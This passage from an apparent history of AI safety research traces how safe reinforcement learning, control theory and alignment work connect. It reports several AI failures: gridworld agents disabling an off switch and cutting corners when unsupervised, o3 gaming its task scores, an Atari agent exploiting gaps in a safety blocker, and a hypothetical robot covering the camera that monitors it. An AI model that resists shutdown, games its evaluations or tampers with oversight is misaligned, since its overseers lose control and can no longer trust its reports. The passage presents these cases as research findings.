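In the address, Dietterich, a leading machine-learning researcher, treated robustness as a single programme and drew on much the same material as Amodei and colleagues. He named misspecified goals as a serious danger, giving the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as soon as possible, but then put the subject aside to concentrate on errors and gaps in the system's model, whereas Amodei and colleagues began by discussing wrong objectives and treated them as a general research problem. Dietterich cites neither Bostrom nor *Concrete Problems*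 in the address, and Amodei and colleagues do not cite Dietterich, so the overlap seems to come from a shared set of methods.

### Reviews and rival histories

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) make the broadest case for continuity, concluding that AI safety is a natural extension of older technological safety practice. They searched two databases of published research in November 2023 and added papers by following references from 11 influential works. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates. When they mapped which terms occur together in the titles and abstracts, safe reinforcement learning formed one of four clusters, alongside supervised learning, adversarial attacks, and the motives for safety research.

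Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search terms partly explain this result. A paper on AI or machine learning qualified for screening if it contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". "Robust" is a common term in statistics, and the largest group of papers in the review deals with noise and outliers. The search terms are not the whole explanation, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh removed about six in seven candidates, including those that gave no clear safety motive. But they also left out online forums where many safety researchers publish, such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A sample of forum posts would probably have contained more about superintelligence and less about robust classifiers.

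The review is also weak evidence about influence. It shows that papers on constrained MDPs and papers on human values can both count as AI safety, but not whether researchers in one area had read work from the other. It also observes that earlier work on safer agents was mainly motivated by technical problems in reinforcement learning, while more recent studies explicitly aim to match an agent's rewards to human goals. This bears more directly on the history, since it is what one would expect if an existing line of research had later acquired a new purpose.

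*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) gives a different short history, in which AI safety originates with philosophers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and *Concrete Problems* turns their concerns into a technical agenda. It connects the problem of side effects in *Concrete Problems*, for instance, to Bostrom's imagined machine that makes paperclips at everyone's expense.

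This account fits part of the citation record. On side effects, Amodei and colleagues cite a 2012 note about agents with reduced impact by Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. On reward hacking, they cite several theoretical papers about agents that tamper with their rewards. The account does not fit safe exploration and distributional shift, where most of the cited work comes from machine learning, control and statistics and does not draw on either philosopher.

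The main study by Roytburg and Miller cannot show whether early safety researchers used this work, because it examined collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They analyzed 6,442 papers on either subject from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups. The conferences cover machine learning, language processing, ethics and security. A study of the link with older engineering would also need to include control theory and operations research conferences and journals, and follow citations back to before 2016.

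Sociological work tends to start from the community and its beliefs. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, among works that treat concern about existential risk as a defining feature of the field. Researchers who select people by that concern will find its philosophical roots, just as those who search for "robust" will find engineering work.

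The answer therefore depends partly on what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose counting any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They reject both the narrower focus on future catastrophes and the increasingly popular view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. On their definition, Hans and colleagues were doing AI safety research in 2008 when they kept a simulated turbine out of dangerous states, and *Concrete Problems* drew one part of the field's attention to another. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also point out that a discipline's boundaries influence what its members are expected to read. *Concrete Problems* recommended García and Fernández's survey, but a newcomer who learned the subject from MIRI's 2014 agenda would have had little reason to read it.

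## Safety ideas with earlier counterparts, and what the older work left out

At least six ideas in the safety literature closely resemble earlier ones. A newcomer who hadn't read the older surveys could easily have reinvented an idea from control theory or reinforcement learning.

| Later idea | Earlier counterpart | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for side effects | Exploration that keeps a way back | A measure of which states the agent can still reach |
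| Agents that delegate to an adviser | Learners that ask a teacher | Someone trusted acts when the agent is unsure |
| Inductive ambiguity identification | "Knows what it knows" learning | The system reports when it can't tell |
| Quantilizers | Conservative policy improvement | The agent stays close to a trusted policy |
| Learning with catastrophes | Worst-case control | The designer prepares for an opponent |
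| Reward hacking | Reward-shaping failures | The agent earns reward without doing the task |

### Reversibility and side effects

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover was allowed to explore only places from which it could probably return home. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, adapted this idea to stop an agent from doing needless damage during a task, even after it has finished learning. They cite Moldovan and Abbeel and explain why they changed the method.

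A strict requirement to preserve the starting state forbids every irreversible act, however useful. The agent could never make an omelette, because it can't unbreak the eggs. Krakovna and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the reward, r − βd, where d measures the agent's effect on the world and β sets the penalty's weight. The agent will then break eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough, but it won't break a vase by walking through it to save a few seconds.

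The starting state is also a poor baseline when the environment changes on its own. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. Nobody can restore the starting state once the customer has eaten the sushi, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt. Comparing the world with one where the agent never acted removes that incentive, but an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt then puts it back after earning the reward, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the world with one where the agent skipped only its latest action.

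Finally, a simple test of whether the agent can get back treats breaking one vase and breaking a hundred as equally bad. Their measure averages the loss of reachability over all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(0, R(s′; x) − R(s; x)),

where s is the current state, s′ is the baseline and R(s; x) is the agent's best chance of getting from s to x, ignoring how long it takes. Suppose a room has ten vases and everything else in it is reversible. Breaking one vase puts half of all states out of reach, so d is 0.5. The second broken vase adds 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. The measure does distinguish one vase from several, but it makes the later ones almost free.

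Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, reached a similar formula from a different direction. They wanted to make even a superintelligent machine safe when its goal is as crude as making paperclips. Their penalty compares the probable future with the machine switched on to the probable future with it never switched on:

R = max over V of | P(V | on) − P(V | off) |,

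where V is a combination of values for perhaps billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. None of their 13 references concerns safe exploration. They had less to borrow than the resemblance suggests, since an action can be irreversible and still have almost no impact. They also acknowledge that the machine calculates R itself and might find a loophole.

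### Asking for help

In Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent can hand any decision to an adviser, who then acts in its place. Kosoy identifies this setting as the one Jeffery Clouse called "ask for help" in 1997, and claims only the regret bound as new. The agent must avoid traps, which are states that permanently reduce the reward it can get.

The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser. At intervals it picks one at random, weighted by probability, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser would sometimes take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, the adviser decides instead.

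After 50 lucky trips on the fast route, Clouse's learner would no longer ask for help, but Kosoy's agent would keep asking as long as a careful adviser would avoid the route under at least one plausible hypothesis. If the agent's planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, Kosoy's bound on requests for help grows only tenfold and her bound on total regret grows a thousandfold. She assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and takes the best action with at least some minimum probability. Her result also covers only a finite list of hypotheses, and the regret bound grows as the list's length to the power 1.5.

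*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) makes the same criticism as Moldovan and Abbeel, that much of reinforcement learning rules out traps by studying only ergodic environments. It proposes an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

### Recognising ambiguity

If every training photograph of a tank shows a cloudy day and every photograph without a tank shows a sunny one, a classifier could learn to detect either tanks or clouds. MIRI's 2016 agenda called the task of noticing this ambiguity "inductive ambiguity identification".

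In 2008 Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh described a learner that "knows what it knows". For each input it must either predict accurately or say "I don't know", after which it sees the correct answer. In the simplest, noise-free version, it keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and predicts only when they all agree. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with 100, one of them correct, says it at most 99 times. Suppose the training photos show tanks only under cloudy skies and scenes without tanks only in sunshine. If the learner's hypotheses included both "tank" and "cloudy", it would say "I don't know" at the first tank in sunshine. If they included "cloudy" but not "tank", it could be confidently wrong.

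MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), based on a talk from the previous year, covers this work under inductive ambiguity identification. Amodei and colleagues cite it under distributional shift and warn that a model family often doesn't contain the true model. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* compares the problem to learning by querying an oracle but doubts that the two are quite the same. A person who noticed the ambiguity might ask which category the designer meant, or produce new pictures that distinguish the categories. This would settle the question before anyone used the system, whereas Li, Littman and Walsh's learner flags the ambiguity only when it receives an ambiguous input.

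### Cautious optimisation and worst cases

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed at MIRI in 2016, limits how hard an agent optimises. It ranks the actions that a trusted source, such as a human driver, might take, and chooses at random from the best fraction q. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted source. If one in 10,000 of the driver's plans has a disastrous flaw that the ranking misses, a quantilizer with q = 1% will choose a flawed plan at most 1% of the time, while a maximiser will always choose one if it ranks highest.

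Conservative policy improvement also keeps an agent near a trusted policy. In 2002 Sham Kakade and John Langford showed how to mix a small amount of a new policy into an old one without lowering expected return, and Thomas and colleagues' tests on old data serve a similar purpose. These methods protect against errors in estimating the return, but they assume that the reward is right. After many approved steps, the policy may be far from where it began. A quantilizer is meant to protect against errors in the objective, so its trusted source has to stay fixed. Amodei and colleagues cite both Taylor's paper and work on robust policy improvement, but don't connect them.

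Paul Christiano's 2016 essay "Learning with catastrophes" proposed training a system against an adversary that searches for situations where the system would cause a catastrophe, meaning an outcome so bad that it must not happen even once. H-infinity control also prepares for an opponent, but its proof covers every disturbance if the controlled system follows the designer's equations. Christiano's approach can reveal only the failures the adversary finds, and it needs someone who can recognise a catastrophe. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, which cites a book on H-infinity control, so he presumably knew of the older approach.

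### Rewards that backfire

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described training a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for moving closer but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. Similarly, a delivery robot that earns 1 point for each metre it moves towards its customer, and loses none for moving away, could earn 10 points on every round trip by driving ten metres forward and ten back.

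Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 how to add such hints safely. The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the customer, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an endless run, the discounted sum of these bonuses is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀),

because all the other terms cancel. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the bonus can't change which one is best.

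*Concrete Problems* cites neither paper in its discussion of reward hacking. It does mention an older engineering case, in which an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. The omitted theorem shows when an added reward is harmless, but it assumes that the original reward is correct, so it would not help with the cleaning robot that closes its eyes.

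### The case that the problem was new

Most of the older methods rely on a person to specify a reward, a cost function or a set of safe states. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares argues that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, but that its program might match human intentions poorly. Amodei and colleagues write that the wrong objective does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

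Suppose the delivery firm records a crash only when the robot is too damaged to continue. On 1% of fast trips, the robot knocks down a cyclist and drives on undamaged. Those trips still record a reward of 10 and a cost of 0, which causes several methods to fail.

| Method | Result with the wrong crash cost |
|---|---|
| Limit on expected cost | The recorded crash rate is 0, so the multiplier stays at 0 and the robot always drives fast |
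| CVaR or worst-case return | Even the worst fast trip records 10, which beats 8 |
| Robust planning | Nature can make collisions more likely, but each one still earns 10 |
| Reachable sets and ways back | A collision isn't a crash state, and the robot can still get home |
| Testing a policy on old data | The always-fast policy has an even chance of approval after about 33,000 test trips, where it needed 160,000 before |
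| Drift detection | Recorded crashes stay at 0 even if collisions become more common |

Human advice is a partial exception, because the adviser's behaviour can supply what the cost function left out. A careful adviser would avoid the fast route, so Kosoy's agent would have reason to keep asking about it, provided that the route was a trap under one of the agent's hypotheses. But Kosoy's guarantee would no longer apply, because it assumes that the adviser sometimes takes the action that is best under the written reward.

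Correcting the cost might not be enough, because the agent may be able to interfere with the measurement. Suppose a collision now costs 100, but the firm learns of collisions only from the robot's own camera, and covering the camera costs the robot 0.5 per trip. Each fast trip then earns 9.5 with the camera covered and 8.9 with it working. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would make the robot safer only if it couldn't interfere with the evidence. With a working camera, its best option would become the slow route, worth 8, so the gain from covering the camera would rise from 0.6 to 1.5.

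The robot in the earlier examples could choose only between two routes. An agent with many more possible actions might discover this action, and Amodei and colleagues worry that an agent whose reward comes from a person could have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues therefore treat avoiding harm under an imperfect objective as a separate problem from choosing a better objective. The older methods were seldom designed for either problem.

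*The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* goes further, arguing that without substantial preventive work, systems more capable than people at many important tasks would probably pursue goals people don't want. This forecast needs more support than the delivery example gives, because the example shows only that better optimisation can't repair a wrong objective, not that future objectives will be badly wrong.

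### The case that engineers already knew it

A safety engineer could reply that the delivery firm made an elementary mistake before any learning began. Hazard analysis starts with a list of the losses to prevent, then works out how the system could cause each one. Any competent list would put injury to other road users near the top, whether or not the robot was damaged too. Safety engineers also try to keep protective equipment independent of the controller, so they would not let the robot control the only camera. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has long argued that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, with the programs working as specified. On this view, a misspecified objective is a familiar kind of requirements error.

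Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compare the categories in *Concrete Problems* with failures of real systems. In one of these failures, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Its software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and its operator was looking at a phone. Managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed an "inadequate safety culture".

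In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car didn't distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system, which is roughly what AI researchers mean by safe interruptibility, but he relied on it too much and did nothing. Investigators found that the car's monitoring of his hands on the wheel did not keep him engaged. Raji and Dobbe conclude that a working override is of little use if the person responsible for it isn't ready to act. Decades earlier, equipment, displays and people had failed together in the X-15 accident.

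Their third case is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. It learned from guidelines and published studies because privacy law kept it from using patient records, and its advice was often too general to help. Raji and Dobbe also say the project shut down because the system could not adapt to a drug breakthrough in 2018. But the article they cite for the shutdown dates from 2017, so the breakthrough can't have been the cause.

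Raji and Dobbe also question the assumption that designers have good intentions and merely fail to express them. Netflix released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and customers sued over privacy. An objective can match a company's intentions and still harm people nobody consulted. Raji and Dobbe therefore want affected groups to help set safety requirements, and they want researchers to test their categories against real accidents.

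*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists their paper as a 2020 workshop contribution and cites the official reports on both car crashes. It also cites Jens Rasmussen, who studied human error in industrial plants. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also draw on research into aviation and hospital safety.

These cases show that overrides and monitoring can fail for reasons outside the learning algorithm. Raji and Dobbe chose each case to illustrate a category, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. Accidents involving cars and a medical adviser also reveal little about a system that can anticipate and evade its safeguards. And hazard analysis covers only the hazards people think of.

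### Wrong goals or unreliable systems

Both sides accept that specifications can be wrong and that systems can malfunction, but they disagree about which will cause the most serious harm. Two delivery robots might each knock down a cyclist on 1% of fast trips, one because its detector often misses cyclists and the other because it detects every cyclist but has no reason to avoid them. A better detector would make only the first robot safer. More capable planning could make the second more dangerous if it found faster routes through crowded streets.

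Robust training, monitoring and sound engineering practice deserve most of the effort if the worst failures come from systems like the near-sighted robot. But if the worst failures come from systems like the indifferent robot, those measures could make such systems pursue the wrong goal more reliably. Researchers would then need ways to learn what people want, and to keep a system correctable when they get this wrong.

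Some failures belong to both groups. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that arguments about dangerous AI goals often cite goal misgeneralisation. In a well-known example from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward had been correct, and the failure had a familiar cause, a change between training and use. But the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, so it had not simply become incompetent.

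Evidence from language models supports both positions. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 manipulated its score in about 30% of runs on a set of research-engineering tasks. In one case it changed how a program's running time was measured instead of making the program faster. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time, so it probably had not misunderstood the request. On a broader set of software tasks the rate was below 1%. The model could often see the scoring code in the research tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

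Alexander Hägele and colleagues tested the distinction more directly in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They gave models the same problem repeatedly and separated consistent errors from those that varied between attempts. A model with a stable wrong goal should make mostly consistent errors. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their errors that varied, and larger models did not reliably have a smaller share of varying errors on hard problems. Hägele and colleagues suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure does not account for how much harm an error does, and a rare but consistent error could be more dangerous than one that varies.

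## The merger in deep reinforcement learning

By 2017 the leading reinforcement learning agents used neural networks to choose actions or estimate their value, an approach called deep reinforcement learning. These agents could learn to play video games from raw images, but researchers had little systematic evidence about how the agents behaved when the reward was wrong or when conditions changed after training. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, tested agents in both situations.

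### Wrong rewards and changed conditions

Leike and colleagues built nine environments on grids of up to 10 by 10 squares. In each, the agent learns from a visible reward function, while a hidden performance function measures how well it does what the designers want. An environment is a robustness problem if the two functions are identical and a specification problem if they differ. The table shows how two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, behaved.

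| Environment | Problem | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Specification | A2C disabled the switch, while Rainbow left it alone |
| Box in the way | Specification | Both pushed the box without regard to whether they could move it back |
| Absent supervisor | Specification | Both took a forbidden shortcut when the supervisor was away |
| Boat race | Specification | Both went back and forth instead of round the track |
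| Tomato watering | Specification | Both used a bucket that made every plant look watered |
| Whisky and gold | Robustness | Rainbow drank the whisky, which made most of its later actions random |
| Lava | Robustness | Both failed when the bridge over the lava moved by one square |
| Friend or foe | Robustness | A2C did well, but Rainbow did badly against an opponent |
| Island | Robustness | Both reached the goal but entered the water over 100 times while learning |

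Leike and colleagues expected the agents to fail the specification problems because the agents were not designed to handle a wrong reward. The robustness failures reveal more about the agents. In the lava environment, reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step loses 1, yet both agents averaged below −70 after the bridge moved. In some episodes they ran straight at the lava, and in others they bumped into the same wall until the end. The averages might have been lower still if Leike and colleagues had not discarded the worst quarter of their training runs.

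Leike and colleagues suggested giving specification problems priority. They argued that an agent can earn more reward by becoming more robust, but that a faulty reward gives it no incentive to correct the fault. This argument applies only to failures that the agent meets during training. The lava agents had always trained with the bridge in the same place, so they had no incentive to prepare for a change in its position.

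Leike and colleagues drew on older work for both kinds of problem. They recommended methods from robust control for the lava, and noted that the boat's reward does not have the form that Ng, Harada and Russell had proved harmless in 1999. In the island environment, the agent could read its distance from the water at every step, but neither A2C nor Rainbow had any way to use a constraint. Leike and colleagues cited two recent proposals that might help, an algorithm that includes the constraint in its updates and a second policy that overrides dangerous actions.

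### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held, Aviv Tamar and Pieter Abbeel introduced the algorithm in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). The paper cited both Altman's book on constrained MDPs and *Concrete Problems*, which had not cited Altman. Tamar and Abbeel had worked on CVaR and safe exploration before 2016.

The Lagrangian method can break a limit many times before its multiplier settles. Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay close to the limit. Measuring the cost of a new policy directly would mean running it, so Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) estimates the cost from data that the current policy πₖ has already collected. At each update it looks for the policy π that solves

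maximise E[A(s, a)]

subject to E[Cₖ] + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π‖πₖ) ≤ δ,

where E[Cₖ] is the expected cost of πₖ and d is the limit. The advantage A(s, a) is the extra return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows πₖ, compared with following πₖ throughout. A_C(s, a) is the same quantity for cost. Both averages use the states that πₖ visits and the actions that π would take there. D is the average relative entropy between the two policies, and the policies within δ of πₖ form the trust region.

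For the delivery robot, the cost estimate is exact because the robot always starts at the depot and makes a single choice. Suppose it takes the fast route on 20% of trips and δ is 0.01. The first update can raise that share only to about 26%. The fifth brings it to 50%, the most the crash limit of 0.005 allows. With accurate data, none of the policies along the way exceeds the limit.

In longer tasks a new policy also visits different states, which the estimate ignores. Achiam and colleagues proved that the new policy's expected cost is at most

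d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that never breaks the limit in theory, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

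Neural networks require further approximations. CPO treats the return and the cost as linear functions of the network's parameters, then shortens the step until the estimated cost is within the limit. If no step in the trust region can meet the limit, CPO takes a step chosen to reduce the cost, regardless of the return.

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots ranging from a point to a humanoid. In one task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. In the other, it collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every environment. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region usually met the limit by the end of training but often exceeded it earlier. With a four-legged robot, the Lagrangian method kept the cost down until the robot learned to run at about the 350th update. The multiplier then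 rose too slowly to prevent a spike in the cost.

Fixed penalties did worse. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the four-legged robot incurred huge costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. The delivery firm had the same difficulty converting a crash limit into a penalty.

Most of these comparisons used a padded cost, which added a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state. CPO came close to the true limit without the padding, but the padding generally helped.

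### A person who blocks dangerous actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried the other approach on three Atari games. They wanted an agent to learn without a single catastrophe, which they defined as any action the human overseer considers unacceptable. Their scheme has three stages:

1. For about four and a half hours, a person watches every frame of a slowed-down game. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty.
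2. A neural network, the Blocker, learns to imitate the person's decisions. The researchers set it to block many harmless actions if necessary, so that it misses as few catastrophes as possible.
3. The Blocker takes over, and the game runs at full speed. Unlike a human teacher, the Blocker never stops watching.

In Pong the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it had to avoid shooting its own barriers. It learned both games well without a catastrophe. The Pong Blocker also worked with other agents, including one that had learned to seek the forbidden zone.

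Road Runner was harder. Dying on the first level counted as a catastrophe, but it let the agent earn extra points by playing part of the level again. An early Blocker worked well at first, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the coyote to kill it, a danger the Blocker failed to detect. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The final rate was one death per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without oversight.

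For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but were free to cause them. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. This is probably because an agent that avoids a mistake stops seeing examples of it, and further training erases what it learned from them. When the researchers froze a trained agent's network and removed the randomness from its choices, the agent stopped attempting catastrophes.

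The labour cost is the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and by the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. For Pong this was

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours.

A more careful agent would have taken far longer to supervise. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a more varied game, Montezuma's Revenge, would require at least a year of human time. They had also chosen catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. Such last-moment prevention is often impossible in a fast-moving task such as driving.

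They suggested, among other remedies, that the agent ask for help only in unfamiliar situations, as García and Fernández's 2012 learner had done. Researchers still cite the experiments in work on human intervention, such as *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025).

### Safety Gym

In 2019, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. Dario Amodei had been the lead author of *Concrete Problems*.

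Ray and colleagues objected to putting safety into the reward for two main reasons. A designer cannot check before training whether a given penalty will produce the required level of safety, and a penalty that leads to a safe final policy may not keep the agent safe while it learns. They also rejected risk measures on the return, because these mix task performance with safety, and Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent be able to get back to states it has left, because it rules out useful irreversible actions.

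Their benchmark, Safety Gym, has three simulated robots: a point, a car and a four-legged machine called Doggo. Each robot has three tasks: going to a goal, pressing the correct button and pushing a box. Each combination of robot and task has one version without dangers and two with them, which makes 18 constrained environments. The dangers include forbidden areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

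In the main tests, the cost is 1 for each step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the limit is an average cost of 25 per episode. Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the final policy's return, its average cost and the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. A cost rate of 0.025 means training episodes had an average cost of 25, equal to the limit. They admitted that the cost rate can hide instability, because an agent that alternates between dangerous and cautious policies can have the same rate as a steady one.

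They compared two ordinary algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of each and with CPO. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, with PPO's results set to 1.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
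| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The simple Lagrangian methods almost eliminated the excess cost, while CPO removed only about 40% of it. This contradicted the 2017 experiments, although Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers. Ray and colleagues inferred that CPO's approximations fail in harder environments. The comparison was not definitive, because they tuned the algorithms by hand, ran each one three times per environment and left out CPO's padded cost.

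The Lagrangian methods also earned much less reward than PPO. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57% of PPO's return with the point robot but only 5% with Doggo, and PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing with Doggo. Ordinary algorithms had taught Doggo to walk, so the difficulty was learning to walk safely.

### Steadying the multiplier

The Lagrangian methods still tended to overshoot the limit and oscillate during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated this as a problem in control engineering. The usual multiplier adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. Such a controller reacts late and keeps pushing after the error has gone. Industrial controllers commonly add a proportional term, which depends on the current error, and a derivative term, which depends on how fast the error is changing. Stooke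 and colleagues did the same:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Δ is the current cost minus the limit, and I is the running sum of Δ, kept at or above zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three K constants, and setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the usual method.

Suppose the limit is 25, the cost has been at the limit so far, and each constant is 0.1. The table shows the multiplier as the cost rises and falls.

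| Cost | Integral only | With proportional term | With all three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 35 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The integral-only multiplier is as high when the cost is 10 below the limit as when the cost was 20 above it. The full version rises sharply at the first violation and falls soon afterwards.

With the usual method, Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot in most Safety Gym environments. The proportional term removed most of it, and the derivative term could prevent the first overshoot. Updating the usual multiplier faster also stopped the oscillation, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and lowered the return. With the proportional term, agents kept high returns and broke the limit less over all of training. Stooke and colleagues claimed the best results so far on the benchmark. However, some of their main Doggo experiments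 allowed a cost of 50 or 200 per episode instead of 25, so those experiments do not show that the method solved the tasks on which the earlier Lagrangian agents had failed. The researchers left a rigorous analysis of the new terms to later work.

### Seldonian algorithms

Philip Thomas's group took a different approach, building on his 2015 tests of new policies on old data. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues published in *Science* in 2019, generalised those tests to any measurable behaviour that a user wants to limit. According to UMass Amherst, they named the resulting algorithms Seldonian after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction.

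The user supplies a measure g, which is positive when behaviour is unacceptable, and a required level of confidence. At 95%, an algorithm that turns data into a policy or model must satisfy

P(g(result) ≤ 0) ≥ 0.95,

where the probability covers the random data. As in the 2015 method, the algorithm tests one candidate on data set aside for the purpose. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

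The 2015 method could approve a policy that doubled the delivery robot's crash rate. A user of a Seldonian algorithm could forbid any increase in the crash rate, and the algorithm would then have at most a 5% chance of approving a policy that raised it.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, where the algorithm adjusted the insulin dose before meals. Although its reward penalised low blood sugar, a standard algorithm often proposed policies that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found better policies with one to five months of data. In another test, on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference in average error within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% confidence.

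These were demonstrations, and Thomas and colleagues did not recommend using the learned policies on patients. Like the 2015 method, the reinforcement learning version needs records from an existing policy. The guarantee becomes approximate if the test relies on convenient statistical assumptions. Thomas and colleagues stated that their framework does not prevent harm that the user never considered.

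### Hand-written costs and unsafe training

Safety Gym's designers knew every object in the simulator and could write an exact cost for each, but designers of real-world systems may overlook something. One version of the goal task contains a vase that the robot can hit at no cost, so an agent can satisfy the constraint and still knock the vase over. Ray and colleagues acknowledged the objection that constraints only move the alignment problem from the reward to the cost.

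They replied that an agent could learn its costs from people, just as it could learn a reward. They also expected costs to transfer better between tasks, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. Safety Gym tested neither conjecture. Saunders and colleagues' Blocker is some evidence for the first, since it learned a constraint from a person's decisions, and in Pong the constraint worked with new agents. In Road Runner, however, the agent scored points by exploiting a gap in what the Blocker had learned.

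Unsafe behaviour during training is a separate problem. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run that exactly met the limit on average would still include 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo's longer training would allow 2.5 million. These steps are harmless in a simulator, but Ray and colleagues justified the benchmark partly by predicting that more agents would have to train in the real world. They conceded that standard agents without a memory or a model of the world must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. They therefore recommended work on agents that remember past dangers or predict new ones.

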